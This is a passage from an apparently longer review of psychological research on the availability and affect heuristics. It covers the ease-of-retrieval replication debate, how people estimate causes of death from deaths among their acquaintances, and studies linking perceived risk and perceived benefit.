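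One of their examples of bias in frequency judgments comes from an experiment about a woman named Linda, whom they described as outspoken and concerned with social justice. One group of students estimated how many of 1,000 such women are bank tellers, and typically chose the range from 13 to 20. Another group estimated how many are both bank tellers and active feminists, and typically chose "more than 50". The second number cannot be larger, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But people probably made this mistake because Linda resembles a feminist, so the experiment is not evidence for availability.

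A different example is better evidence for availability than the letter study. People estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of text end in "ing", and how many have N as their sixth letter. The median estimate for "ing" was nearly three times as high, although every seven-letter word that ends in "ing" has N as its sixth letter. This is an error whatever the text contains, so a poor choice of text can't explain it.

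Shrinkage does not explain this error either. It preserves the order of estimates, so it cannot make words ending in "ing" seem more numerous than the larger group that contains them.

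## Ease of retrieval against amount recalled

The "ing" error, like most results in the 1973 article, does not show whether people judged by ease of retrieval or by the amount recalled.

In the famous-names experiment in the same article, Tversky and Kahneman played groups of people a recording of 39 names, 19 of them very famous people of one sex and 20 of them less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people who then judged whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Another 86 people wrote down the names they remembered. On average they recalled 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others.

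In this study the researchers knew which names participants had heard and also measured recall, but the result still fits both kinds of availability. A participant would answer "women" whether she counted more women among the names she remembered or only noticed how easily the women's names came to mind.

Raghubir and Menon (2005) describe the inference people make when they judge by ease of recall. People believe that any one event of a given kind is easier to recall when memory holds many of them, so when they find recall easy, they conclude that there are many such events. To test whether people reason this way, a researcher has to separate ease from amount, for instance by asking people to recall more examples than they can comfortably find.

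### Six examples or twelve

Norbert Schwarz and colleagues separated ease of retrieval from amount recalled in *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (1991). They asked students to describe either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, and then to rate how assertive they were. Most people can think of six such occasions fairly easily but find twelve hard. If the students had judged by the amount recalled, those who described twelve should have rated themselves more assertive. In the first experiment they rated themselves less assertive, averaging 5.2 on a ten-point scale against 6.3 for those who described six. Other students described unassertive behaviour, and they rated themselves more assertive after twelve examples (6.2 on average) than after six (5.2).

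Schwarz and colleagues concluded that the students had treated the difficulty of recalling examples as information about how assertive they were. A student who struggles to find a twelfth example may think that a really assertive person would find one easily. But recalling twelve examples differs from recalling six in other ways, any of which might have lowered the ratings.

In a third experiment, the researchers played music during the recall task and led some students to believe that it was affecting their memory. These students could attribute how easy or hard the task felt to the music rather than to themselves, which left only the examples as evidence of their assertiveness. According to Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998), they rated themselves as more assertive after recalling twelve examples than after six. The belief about the music should not have had this effect if the longer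 lists had simply been unconvincing.

### The published record

Many psychologists went on to use the same method to study other judgments. Weingarten and Hutchinson's *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (2017) combined 582 results from 263 studies in 142 papers. It separated conditions in which the original researchers expected the usual effect from those in which they expected to weaken or reverse it, as with the music. It also separated judgments about the thing recalled, such as assertiveness, from more remote ones, such as how far away New York felt after people listed reasons for liking or disliking it.

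When people judged the thing they were recalling, being asked for fewer examples correlated with a higher judgment, at an average of 0.25 in ordinary conditions. Where researchers had tried to undo the effect, the average was −0.18, and one of the changes that reversed it was giving people another explanation for how easy or hard recall felt. This is a difficulty for the argument in *Ease-of-Retrieval as an Automatic Input in Judgments* (Menon and Raghubir, 2003) that people use ease unintentionally and that it keeps influencing them even after they have reason to discount it.

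Weingarten and Hutchinson also estimated how much of the effect depends on felt ease, using 143 results from the ordinary conditions for which they had data on how easy participants found the task. They calculated the part that passes through ease by multiplying the effect of the request on felt ease by the relation between felt ease and judgment with the request held constant. This part averaged 0.114. The part that remained with felt ease held constant averaged 0.105, so ease seems to account for about half of the effect.

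The share of the effect that ease explains is uncertain. A crude measure of ease makes the share look too small, but people who consider themselves very assertive may also find every task easy, which would make it look too large. After allowing for plausible amounts of both errors, Weingarten and Hutchinson concluded that ease usually accounts for less than half of the effect.

The other part of the result goes in the direction that ease of retrieval predicts. Reading availability as the amount recalled cannot explain it, because people who relied on the amount would give higher judgments after the longer list.

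### What else changes when people list twelve examples

The quality of the examples is one possible explanation. A student's twelfth example of assertiveness is probably weaker than her second, and ending on weak examples may leave a poor impression. In 1996, Michaela Wänke, Herbert Bless and Barbara Biller tested a similar idea by having some people write arguments about public transport and others read them. The writers showed the ease effect, but the readers found longer lists more persuasive, so the later arguments evidently did not make the lists less persuasive to people who had not struggled to produce them.

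However, readers see only the examples the writer lists. Zakary Tormala and colleagues proposed in 2007 that people who have to find many examples also think of more counterexamples. A student searching for a twelfth assertive act may remember several occasions when she kept quiet, which would lower her rating of her own assertiveness but not appear in her list.

Students may also infer from the request how many examples are normal. A student asked for twelve examples may assume that an assertive person could supply twelve, and rate herself lower if she manages only nine, however easy or hard the task felt. The music experiment does not rule this out, because students could blame the music for a short list as well as for their difficulty. Both accounts imply that a bigger gap between the two requests should produce a bigger effect, since the longer list becomes harder to complete and sets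 a higher standard, but Weingarten and Hutchinson found that the size of the gap made little difference.

They also found little support for the idea that participants were merely responding to a cue from the researcher. Ulrich Kühnen had suggested in 2010 that asking people how easy the task was before asking for their judgment revealed the experiment's purpose. But studies that asked about ease first did not have reliably larger effects.

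### Whether the effect is real

These explanations assume the effect is real, but the original evidence for it was thin. The first experiment had about 36 participants, and its result fell just short of the usual standard of significance. The third had eight groups of about ten people, and among students who had no reason to discount how easily examples came to mind, the difference between recalling six and twelve examples was not significant for either assertive or unassertive behaviour.

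Journals also tend to publish only significant results. A small study reaches significance only if it finds a large effect, so the smallest published studies tend to report the largest effects. Statisticians correct for this by plotting each study's effect against its standard error, a measure of imprecision that shrinks as the sample grows, and fitting a line. The line's value at zero standard error estimates what a perfectly precise study would find.

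Weingarten and Hutchinson estimated the effect at 0.10 with this method and 0.19 with a variant that uses the square of the standard error. They preferred the higher estimate, as is usual when the lower one differs significantly from zero. They interpret the results to mean that publication bias inflates the effect by a quarter to a third but does not account for all of it.

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack disputed this on his blog, Replication Index, in *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021). He could closely reproduce their figures by giving every result the same weight, regardless of sample size. Seven results came from fewer than ten people each, and six of those were parts of a single dissertation on 198 children. These imprecise results showed only modest effects, so they flattened the line and raised the estimate at zero error. When Schimmack weighted results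 by sample size, the estimate fell to 0.006, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.05.

He then built a new collection with one main test from each published study, and again found an effect of about zero. Of its 128 studies, 83 percent reported significant results, but the distribution of their p-values implied that only about 8 percent of all the tests researchers had run would have been significant.

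His post has not been peer reviewed, and he concedes that a few very large samples strongly influence his weighted line. The largest came from a team, including Jon Krosnick, that had failed to find the effect, so the reanalysis is not independent of that result. Still, those large samples are the best evidence on the original experiment.

Yeager, Krosnick and colleagues (2019), in *Moderation of Classic Social Psychological Effects by Demographics*, tested seven well-known findings on representative samples of American adults. Six held up, but the effect of listing few or many examples did not. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021), in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, found no such effect on witnesses' confidence in three experiments, or on assertiveness when they then repeated the original study.

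The table compares these tests with the two earliest experiments. The correlations, calculated from the test results that Schimmack lists, show the size of each effect but not its direction.

| Test | People | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz and colleagues, first experiment | 36 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Schwarz and colleagues, second experiment | about 150 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Yeager and colleagues | 1,325 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
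| Groncki and colleagues, repeat of the original | 661 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

If the true correlation were only 0.10, the lower of Weingarten and Hutchinson's corrected estimates, a study of 1,325 people would detect it about 97 percent of the time and one of 661 people about 75 percent. It is very unlikely that both would miss it. Several smaller replications had reported success, including one with 20 people and an effect of more than a standard deviation, but Schimmack found that none had a p-value below 0.005. Their p-values were also suspiciously similar, since chance should make the results of small studies vary more.

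In three of Groncki and colleagues' four studies, people who had to recall more found the task harder but their judgments stayed the same, so the method did not fail because recalling twelve examples was too easy. *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning* (Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm, 2025) reports a similar result from two preregistered experiments with 392 people, which studied how people come to like or dislike things they have seen alongside pleasant or unpleasant ones. The number of memories requested changed how easy people found the task but not what they liked.

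Assertiveness may be a poor choice of topic for these experiments, because most adults have a settled view of how assertive they are and a few minutes of difficult recall may not shift it. Weingarten and Hutchinson found smaller effects among people with firm attitudes, and Schimmack thought the effect might be real for judgments about which people have little stored information. His best candidates were three experiments in which people who recalled a few cheap products rated a shop as less expensive than people who recalled many. Nobody had repeated these in a large preregistered study when he wrote.

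### From assertiveness to deaths

Some experiments have applied the method to risk, mainly to people's own health. In a 1998 study, Alexander Rothman and Schwarz asked men to recall things they did that affected their chances of heart disease. Men with no family history of the disease showed the ease effect. Those with a family history, who presumably thought harder about the question, felt more vulnerable after recalling more risky habits. Neither group recalled deaths or estimated how many people die of heart disease.

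Experiments on judgments of likelihood and frequency are more relevant to lethal risk than those on attitudes or traits. Weingarten and Hutchinson found no consistent difference between the results for the two kinds of judgment, which gives some reason to apply findings from one to the other. Some of this evidence is unreliable, though. Five of the strongest results in Schimmack's collection came from Lawrence Sanna and colleagues, and Sanna later retracted eight articles, including one on ease of retrieval, under suspicion of fraud.

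Wänke, Schwarz and Bless tested estimates of frequency directly in *The availability heuristic revisited* (1995). They gave participants an irrelevant feature of the setting, like the music, that could seem to explain why recall was easy or difficult. Estimates were lowest among people who thought this feature had helped them recall and highest among those who thought it had hindered them. This is what we would expect if people infer frequency from ease of recall and correct for outside help. But only 28 students took part, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

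Ease of retrieval might influence estimates of deaths more than ratings of one's own character, because someone may have a settled opinion of their character but no idea how many Americans die of emphysema. The failed replications therefore leave open whether people use ease to judge death tolls. However, people who fill in a questionnaire about 41 causes of death do not try to list twelve examples of each. If ease affects their answers, it must do so as a fleeting impression, and experiments that make people struggle to recall examples may reveal little about that.

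A researcher who tried the method on deaths would also have to deal with the hint in the request itself. Asking people to name twelve acquaintances who died of a stroke suggests that strokes are common, which should raise their estimates, while the difficulty of thinking of twelve should lower them. The two effects could cancel out even if people did judge frequency by ease of recall.

Hertwig and colleagues compared explanations of people's judgments about causes of death. They noted that psychologists often manipulate ease of retrieval but rarely measure it, and they estimated it from how often a term such as "heart attack" appears in print. This estimate predicted people's choices less well than the number of deaths people could recall among family, friends and acquaintances. Print frequency is an indirect measure, however, since a familiar phrase does not necessarily make actual deaths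 easy to recall.

For causes of death, the evidence better supports the amount recalled than ease of retrieval. Ease plausibly influences judgments about unfamiliar things, but there is little reliable evidence that it does. People who judge by the amount recalled should think a disaster that has never happened is improbable, because they have no cases to recall, but people who judge by ease may think it likely if they find it easy to imagine.

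## Estimating deaths from one's own acquaintances

Tversky and Kahneman gave the example of recalling heart attacks among one's acquaintances, and Hertwig and colleagues developed it into a full account of how people judge risks by the number of cases they recall. On this account, someone who wonders whether more people die of heart attacks or of breast cancer thinks of the family members, friends and acquaintances who died of each, and picks the cause with more deaths. The person uses their social circle as a small sample of the population.

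### What 150 acquaintances can reveal

Suppose a woman in a country of 100 million people has 150 acquaintances and remembers every death among them over ten years. Her memory covers 1,500 person-years (150 × 10). If she scales up her count to the whole country, each death she remembers represents about 67,000 deaths a year (100 million ÷ 1,500). The table shows what people in her position would find for two causes of death.

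| | Kills 1 in 1,000 a year | Kills 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual deaths a year | 100,000 | 100 |
| Average number of cases among 150 people in ten years | 1.5 | 0.0015 |
| People who know no case, and so estimate zero | 22.3% | 99.85% |
| People who know one case, and so estimate 67,000 | 33.5% | 0.15% |
| People who know more than one case | 44.2% | almost nobody |

If many people did this, their estimates would average out to the right number for both causes. For the rare cause, though, one person in 670 would say 67,000 and everyone else would say zero. Nearly everyone would underestimate it, which is the reverse of the primary bias. Simple counting therefore cannot explain why students in 1978 estimated that botulism killed hundreds of people a year when it killed two.

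Counting works better for comparisons. The woman would correctly pick the common cause over the rare one 78 percent of the time, have no basis for choosing 22 percent of the time, and almost never be wrong. But if she compared the rare cause with one that kills 1 in 100,000, she would know of no death from either 98 percent of the time, even though one is ten times as common as the other.

At the American death rates of the 1970s, she could expect to remember about five deaths from heart disease. She would have about one chance in eight of knowing a murder victim, and one in 1,500 of knowing someone killed by a tornado.

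### Four accounts of how people choose

Hertwig and colleagues tested this account against three others. The last column of the table shows the typical gap, in percentage points, between each account's predictions and the actual share of people who chose a cause, across 736 pairs.

| Account | What people consult | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Availability by recall | Cases in their social circle | 19.8 |
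| Regressed frequency | A fairly accurate record of each cause, pulled toward the average | 20.5 |
| Fluency | How readily they process the cause's name | 26.6 |
| Risk category | The average toll for that kind of hazard | 29.2 |

To get predictions from recall, the researchers asked separate groups to write down how many cases they knew of. If a group remembered 30 deaths from heart attacks and 10 from breast cancer, the account predicted that about 75 percent of people would choose heart attacks. To get predictions from fluency, they counted how often phrases such as "died from breast cancer" appeared in an archive of German newspapers.

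For regressed frequency, they moved each true figure a tenth of the way toward the average for its list. They took that fraction from a 1983 study of students' estimates, and shrank the recall and newspaper counts too. This is cruder than shrinking on a logarithmic scale. The average for the 41 causes of death was about 41,000, because the list included totals such as "all disease". The rule therefore puts lightning (7 deaths) at about 4,070 and homicide (800 deaths) at about 4,790, and would predict that only 54 percent of people choose homicide over lightning.

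The researchers used three lists: the 41 causes of death from 1978, 24 types of cancer, and 24 infectious diseases that German law made notifiable. People judged the number of new cases instead of deaths for the cancers and infections. In Study 1, 110 students compared pairs from one of the lists. Recall and regressed frequency were the best predictors overall, but newspaper mentions predicted the order of choices between cancers better than either.

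In Study 2, 80 students each compared all 276 pairs of cancers or of infections. This time, the researchers predicted each student's choices from that student's own answers where they could. They measured fluency by how quickly the student recognised a disease's name, and treated differences under a tenth of a second as too small to notice.

| Account | Pairs for which it gave a prediction | Correct for cancers | Correct for infections |
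|---|---|---|---|
| Availability by recall | 24% | 78.0% | 62.7% |
| Fluency (recognition speed) | 77% | 69.8% | 56.6% |
| Regressed frequency | 100% | 62.8% | 62.1% |

Recall made few predictions because many students knew nobody with either disease. Regressed frequency keeps the diseases in their true order, so it predicts that everyone will answer every question correctly, which makes its score equal to the students' accuracy.

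In Study 3, 164 students estimated the yearly number of deaths or cases. The researchers could test recall only on how the students ranked the risks, because students who remember two deaths cannot turn them into a national figure without some idea of how many acquaintances they have. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, recall and regressed frequency both scored 0.74 for the causes of death and 0.60 for the infections, and they were within 0.02 of each other for the cancers. The risk-category account, which uses only the knowledge that diseases kill more people than accidents and accidents more than natural hazards, also scored 0.74 for the causes of death.

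In all three studies, half the students could earn more by being accurate, and they did no better than the others.

### Why recall and regressed frequency tied

Counting remembered deaths and keeping a record of frequencies are different processes, but they often give the same answer because people usually know more victims of common causes. Across the 41 causes of death, the number of cases recalled correlated with the true toll at 0.87, compared with 0.43 for newspaper mentions.

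Pooling made recall resemble the actual frequencies of death even more closely. The predictions in Study 1 combined the memories of 40 to 60 people, which amounts to a survey of thousands of acquaintances, whereas each student making a choice could draw on only one circle.

The two accounts also failed on different questions. In 199 of the 736 pairs, most people chose the less common cause. Regressed frequency can never predict this, whereas recall predicted it for 162 of those pairs. But recall also wrongly predicted a majority error in 74 pairs that most people got right. Overall, recall correctly predicted the majority's choice in about 85 percent of the pairs, and regressed frequency did so in 73 percent. Their average errors, which depend on the size of the misses, were about equal.

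Hertwig and colleagues also checked which account predicted most of each student's choices on the pairs where the accounts disagreed. Among the students they could classify, recall did best for 22 of 31 in the cancer group, while regressed frequency did best for 17 of 26 in the infection group. They concluded that people have several strategies and switch between them, for instance when they can't think of any cases. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since a failure of one strategy can always be explained as the use of another.

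### Deaths in one's own age group

A social circle is a biased sample if its members are unusually young. If a third of the population is over 50 but only 15 of a student's 150 acquaintances are, the student will hear of less than a third as many stroke deaths as someone with a representative circle.

According to Hertwig and colleagues, the economists Benjamin and Dougan argued in 1997 that paying attention to the people around one is a sensible way to judge health and safety risks, and they found signs in the 1978 data that people respond to deaths in their own age group. Knowing what kills people of one's own age is more useful for staying alive than knowing the national total. Benjamin, Dougan and Buschena published new estimates in 2001, which Pachur included among the further datasets in his reanalysis.

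Deaths among a young person's acquaintances can be a lopsided sample. In a Swiss study by Pachur and colleagues, students with an average age of 25 recalled an average of 1.92 acquaintances killed in motor vehicle accidents and 1.78 who had died of heart disease, although heart disease killed 43 times as many people. The students' typical estimates were 500 deaths a year from motor vehicle accidents and 1,000 from heart disease, so they knew that heart disease killed more people but greatly underestimated how many times more.

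The 1978 comparisons between students and members of the League of Women Voters give mixed support to the age-group account. League members, who were probably older, exaggerated deaths from accidents relative to stroke less than the students did, as the account predicts, but they exaggerated deaths from pregnancy relative to appendicitis slightly more. League members were also better informed, so a survey that recorded each person's age and knowledge would be a fairer test.

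### Recall against dread

Pachur and colleagues tested recall against the affect heuristic, which they defined as judging the more dreaded cause of death to be the more common. They measured dread by having people rate each cause on 12 characteristics, such as whether it kills many people at once. In their second study they also asked people directly how much dread each cause aroused, and this single question worked about as well.

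In the first study, 33 students judged 24 cancers, and in the second, 85 students judged the 41 causes of death. Students in both studies judged frequency and said how many Swiss francs the government should spend to prevent one death from each cause. Some students in the second study instead chose which of two causes carried "a higher risk of dying from it".

The table shows how often each heuristic correctly predicted people's choices, counting only pairs for which both made a prediction. The researchers inferred the spending choices from the amounts people named.

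| Judgment | Recall | Dread |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers: judged frequency | 74.0% | 54.4% |
| Cancers: spending to prevent a death | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| 41 causes: judged frequency | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| 41 causes: spending to prevent a death | 77.6% | 75.1% |
| 41 causes: perceived riskiness | 78.9% | 76.6% |

Recall of victims predicted judged frequency better than dread did, and the other differences were small enough to be chance. Among the 41 causes, recall, dread and the true death toll all rose together, so the availability and affect accounts made mostly the same predictions. The cancers test the two accounts better, because dread of a cancer was unrelated to how many of its victims people knew.

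These comparisons cover at most 23 percent of the pairs, because in the rest the deaths people recalled did not favor either cause. In those remaining pairs, dread predicted about 61 percent of choices about which cancer was more frequent, and up to 65 percent of such choices among the 41 causes. A count that also included deaths people remembered from news and fiction predicted 49.5 percent, no better than chance.

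The researchers also tested combinations. In the second study, a rule of consulting recall first, and dread only if recall gave no answer, best fit 35 percent of the students, and a rule of adding the two together best fit 32 percent. A single heuristic best fit only 16 percent. Most participants in both studies were young women. Neither study manipulated what participants remembered or felt, so the results are only correlational.

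### An experiment with two deaths or eight

Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, manipulated both availability and affect. He asked 143 Americans online about 11 causes of death. For each cause, he randomly assigned them to write down either two or eight people they knew who had died of it, and randomly showed or withheld an unpleasant picture, such as a car crash. They then estimated the yearly deaths from that cause and said how much public money should go to saving one person from it.

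People asked for eight deaths gave a median estimate of 30,000, compared with 25,000 for those asked for two. They also proposed spending more, with a median of $50,000 compared with $40,000. Both effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.04. The pictures made no detectable difference to either answer.

If people had judged by ease of retrieval, the harder request should have lowered their estimates. The result fits judging by the amount recalled, but 62.5 percent of the answers were zero, so people did not recall much. Efendić meant the larger number partly as a hint that more cases might exist, and people could also have taken eight as an anchor. When he looked only at answers from people who could think of nobody, he found no significant effect. This counts somewhat against the number working only as a hint, but the overall effect was so small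 that a null result in part of the data is weak evidence.

The comparison with affect is even weaker, because the pictures changed people's feelings by only about one point on a 100-point scale. The experiment could therefore show little about how a strong feeling would change estimates. Efendić suggests that remembering more deaths makes people feel worse, which raises their estimates, but his statistical test barely supported this and he did not argue for it strongly.

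One pair of figures in the article also looks wrong. Only 31 percent of people could think of no acquaintance who had been murdered, while 81 percent could think of none who had died of a heart attack, although heart attacks killed almost six times as many Americans. The median estimates were 145,000 for homicide and 10,000 for heart attacks. These figures would make sense if the two causes had been swapped. Such an error would undermine the article's finding that neither manipulation changed people's accuracy, but it would not affect the comparison between two deaths and eight.

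### Stopping at the nearest circle

Most models of frequency judgment assume that people add up all the cases they remember, according to *The Mind as an Intuitive Pollster* (Pachur, Hertwig and Rieskamp, 2012). The same three psychologists proposed a rule that takes less effort in *Intuitive judgments of social statistics* (2013). To judge which of two causes of death is more common, a person using this rule searches one social circle at a time, starting with the closest, and decides as soon as a circle contains more deaths from one cause than the other.

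Suppose a man's aunt died of leukaemia and five of his colleagues died of heart attacks. He will say that heart attacks kill more people if he counts everyone, but he will say leukaemia if he stops at his family, because he never gets as far as his colleagues. The researchers found that this stopping rule described people's judgments about as well as its competitors. In 2021, Schulze, Hertwig and Pachur turned it into a more flexible model in which people can differ in the order they search and in how clear a difference they need before they stop.

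People can sometimes stop early without losing much accuracy. Schulze and Pachur (2019), in *Going round in circles*, describe how consulting more people brings diminishing returns, depending partly on how unequal the true frequencies are. In the example of the 150 acquaintances, doubling the circle to 300 cuts the chance of knowing no victim of the common cause from 22 to 5 percent. Doubling it again to 600 nearly eliminates that chance, but the chance of knowing a victim of the rare cause is still below 1 percent.

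### Causes that no acquaintance has died of

People's acquaintances are a sensible guide to how often something kills when it is fairly common, strikes people like those acquaintances about as often as anyone else, and kills at a steady rate. Disasters don't kill at a steady rate. Suppose one disaster kills a million people in the country of 100 million about once every thousand years. It kills 1,000 people a year on average, but in 99 decades out of 100 nobody would know a victim. Asking more people would not help, because they have all lived through the same decade without a disaster.

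People who know no victim do not conclude that nobody dies. None of the 85 Swiss students recalled an acquaintance who had died of syphilis or of vitamin poisoning, yet their typical estimates were 12 and 10 deaths a year, when the true figures were 1 and 0. In the cancer study, none of the 33 students knew anyone who had died of four of the cancers:

| Cancer | Actual deaths a year | Typical estimate |
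|---|---|---|
| Penis | 10 | 40 |
| Connective tissue | 94 | 45 |
| Mouth and throat | 351 | 60 |
| Rectum | 437 | 80 |

The students ranked these four correctly, so they must have known something about them from another source. But the true figures differ by up to a factor of 43 and the estimates by only a factor of two, as one would expect if people with little information stay close to a typical value.

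Not knowing any victims therefore leads people to underestimate deaths from some causes and overestimate deaths from others. No one can recall victims of an unprecedented disaster, so people have to judge its likelihood some other way. If they rely on dread, as the Swiss students seem to have done, they should think a frightening disaster more likely than a dull one, even though neither has ever happened.

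## Perceived risk, perceived benefit and the affect heuristic

People can have a feeling about a danger without knowing of a single victim. If they judge risks by how they feel, they can judge a disaster that has never happened in much the same way as a car crash. The main evidence that people judge risks by feeling comes from studies that asked them how risky and how beneficial various activities and technologies are, then compared the two sets of answers. These studies measured how risky people thought something was, not how often they thought it caused harm.

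People often rate riskier things as less beneficial. Finucane and colleagues argue that across real activities, risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together. Very useful activities can be dangerous or safe, but few activities are both dangerous and useless, because society would ban them. If a third of all activities were useful and dangerous, a third useful and safe, and a third useless and safe, the correlation between risk and benefit would be 0.5.

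However, the expected correlation depends heavily on which activities a researcher lists. Adding an equal number of activities that are both dangerous and useless to the example reduces the correlation to zero, and adding more makes it negative. People who rated every activity accurately would then also show an inverse relation.

### The 1978 ratings and their replication

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues published ratings of 30 activities and technologies by 76 people from the Oregon League of Women Voters. Some people judged only risks and others only benefits, and the researchers told them to ignore the other. Participants gave the item they judged lowest a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item that seemed twice as risky got a 20.

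Fischhoff and his colleagues found little systematic relation between the risks and benefits that people perceived, although Finucane and colleagues cite their study as evidence of an inverse relation.

*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) reports a 2013 repeat of the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online, of whom 42 judged benefits and 33 judged risks. The activities ranked in nearly the same order as in 1978, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for benefits and 0.83 for risks. Perceived risk and perceived benefit were again almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.07.

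| Activity or technology | Perceived benefit | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Police work | 61 | 54 |
| Nuclear power | 58 | 64 |
| Electric power | 86 | 33 |
| Vaccinations | 70 | 20 |
| Food colouring | 17 | 17 |
| Handguns | 26 | 77 |
| Smoking | 13 | 56 |

Handguns and vaccinations fit an inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit, but police work scores high on both and food colouring low on both, so the four cases together show no overall relation.

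The 1978 participants did accept higher risk from activities they considered more beneficial. They said how much safer or riskier each activity would have to be for its risk to be acceptable, and the acceptable level correlated with perceived benefit at 0.42 among those who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits. In 2013 these correlations were −0.19 and −0.12, and neither differed reliably from zero.

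Participants in both studies also rated the activities on nine characteristics, such as how new the risk is and whether it kills many people at once. These ratings fell into two groups, which psychologists call dread risk and unknown risk. Dread became a central idea in research on risk perception, and the affect heuristic grew partly out of it. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants rated surgery 4.58 on a seven-point scale of dread, second only to nuclear power at 5.28, but they also considered it the second most beneficial item. People can evidently dread surgery and still think well of it, so dread is not the same as the overall good or bad impression on which the affect heuristic relies.

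Ratings of handguns moved almost two points towards "catastrophic" on another seven-point scale between 1978 and 2013. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that mass shootings were easy to recall because one in Florida had left seven people dead in July 2013. They didn't measure what came to participants' minds, so availability is again an explanation after the fact.

### Linking the ratings to liking

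Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, measured the relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit in two ways and concluded that people confound risk with benefit. They linked this to a person's overall evaluation of each activity. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it tended to do the opposite.

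This pattern does not show whether the feeling or the judgments came first. A woman who dislikes nuclear power might think it dangerous and of little use as a result, or she might have come to dislike it because of those judgments. Finucane and colleagues thought the feeling comes first, following the psychologist Robert Zajonc, who argued in 1980 that people often react emotionally before they think. They ran two experiments to test this.

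### Judging against the clock

In Study 1, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia to rate, from 1 to 7, the risks and benefits to Australian society of 23 items, including cars, chemical plants and roller blades. For 28 of the students, an on-screen clock ran out after 5.2 seconds, and the computer then beeped until they answered. The other 26 had no time limit.

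The researchers reasoned that people in a hurry are less able to weigh pros and cons and will rely more on feeling. If feeling produces the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit, hurrying people should strengthen it. The researchers calculated the relation in several ways.

| Correlation between judged risk and judged benefit | With time limit | Without time limit |
|---|---|---|
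| Group averages, across 23 items | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| Group averages, without cigarettes and solar power | −0.69 | −0.62 |
| One person's ratings, across 21 items (average person) | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Different people's ratings of one item (average item) | −0.37 | −0.12 |

The correlations of group averages are large, but they are weak evidence about feelings. Students rated cigarettes as very risky and of little benefit, and solar power as the reverse, and they were presumably right. Correlations between different people's ratings of the same item are more informative, because cigarettes are equally dangerous to Australian society whoever rates them. If the students who rate an item as more beneficial also rate it as less risky, something about the students must connect the two ratings.

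The time limit made the most difference to these correlations. They became more negative for 19 of the 23 items, and for alcoholic drinks the correlation fell from 0.07 to −0.71. The correlations were significantly negative for 13 items under the time limit and for two without it. Students who had no time limit and thought an item beneficial were hardly more likely than others to think it safe.

The evidence is weak for such an influential finding. The time limit shortened students' responses by only about a second per item. The difference between −0.45 and −0.33 fell just short of significance even in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and a two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.11. The same students also rated all 19 items, so the items are not independent confirmations.

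### Information about one side only

In Study 2, Finucane and colleagues gave University of Oregon students information about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology and tested whether this changed their opinion of the other. The article reports 213 participants in one place and 219 in another, and the four groups add up to 219.

The students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short passage about each technology and rated all three again. One group read that the risks were high, a second that the risks were low, a third that the benefits were high and a fourth that the benefits were low. For nuclear power, the high-risk passage described radioactive waste and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, while the low-risk passage described a good safety record and strict regulation. The high-benefit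 passage said that nuclear power reduces the need for imported oil, and the low-benefit passage said that solar power, wind and energy saving could replace it.

Finucane and colleagues reasoned that a passage about a technology's risk gives an analytical reader no reason to change their opinion of its benefit. But if people judge both by their overall feeling about the technology, the passage should change that feeling and therefore both ratings. Learning that a technology's risk is low should make it seem more beneficial, and learning that its benefit is low should make it seem riskier.

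The students who read that nuclear power was safe lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage had not mentioned benefits.

Four kinds of passage and three technologies made 12 such cases. For each case, the researchers calculated a t-value, the average change in a rating divided by its standard error, for the rating the passage was about and for the other rating. Across the 12 cases, the two sets of t-values had a correlation of −0.75, or −0.74 as the later replicators give it, with a 95 percent interval from −0.92 to −0.30. This means that when one average rating went up, the other usually went down, but it does not show how closely any one person's ratings of risk and benefit agree.

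In 10 of the 12 cases, the rating of the attribute that the information left out, either risk or benefit, moved in the predicted direction. Both exceptions involved information that benefits were low, one for nuclear power and one for food preservatives.

Individual students fit the predicted pattern much less consistently than the averages did. The passage moved the rating it was about in the intended direction in only 331 of 657 attempts (219 students, each with three technologies). In those 331 cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45 percent of the time, stayed the same 31 percent and moved the opposite way 23 percent. The tendency in the predicted direction was real, but the full pattern appeared in fewer than a quarter of all attempts.

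Finucane and colleagues compared the effect to the halo effect, in which people who like something credit it with other good qualities. They thought a shared feeling was the simplest explanation for both studies' results, but acknowledged that neither study rules out more deliberate reasoning. Slovic, Finucane and Alhakami later deposited the material from the information experiment in a public archive (*Affect, Reason, and Decision Making*, 2009).

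### The information experiment on a larger scale

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, published online in 2021 by Emir Efendić and colleagues, replicated Study 2. They chose it because many studies had found the inverse relation but few had produced it by experiment. They knew of no earlier direct replication. They used the original passages and technologies, registered their plans in advance, and analysed answers from 776 people in the United States and 776 in the United Kingdom.

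When they repeated the original calculation with 12 t-values, the correlation was −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one. The effect had not necessarily grown since 2000, because larger samples make each t-value less noisy, which moves the correlation closer to −1 even if people respond exactly as before.

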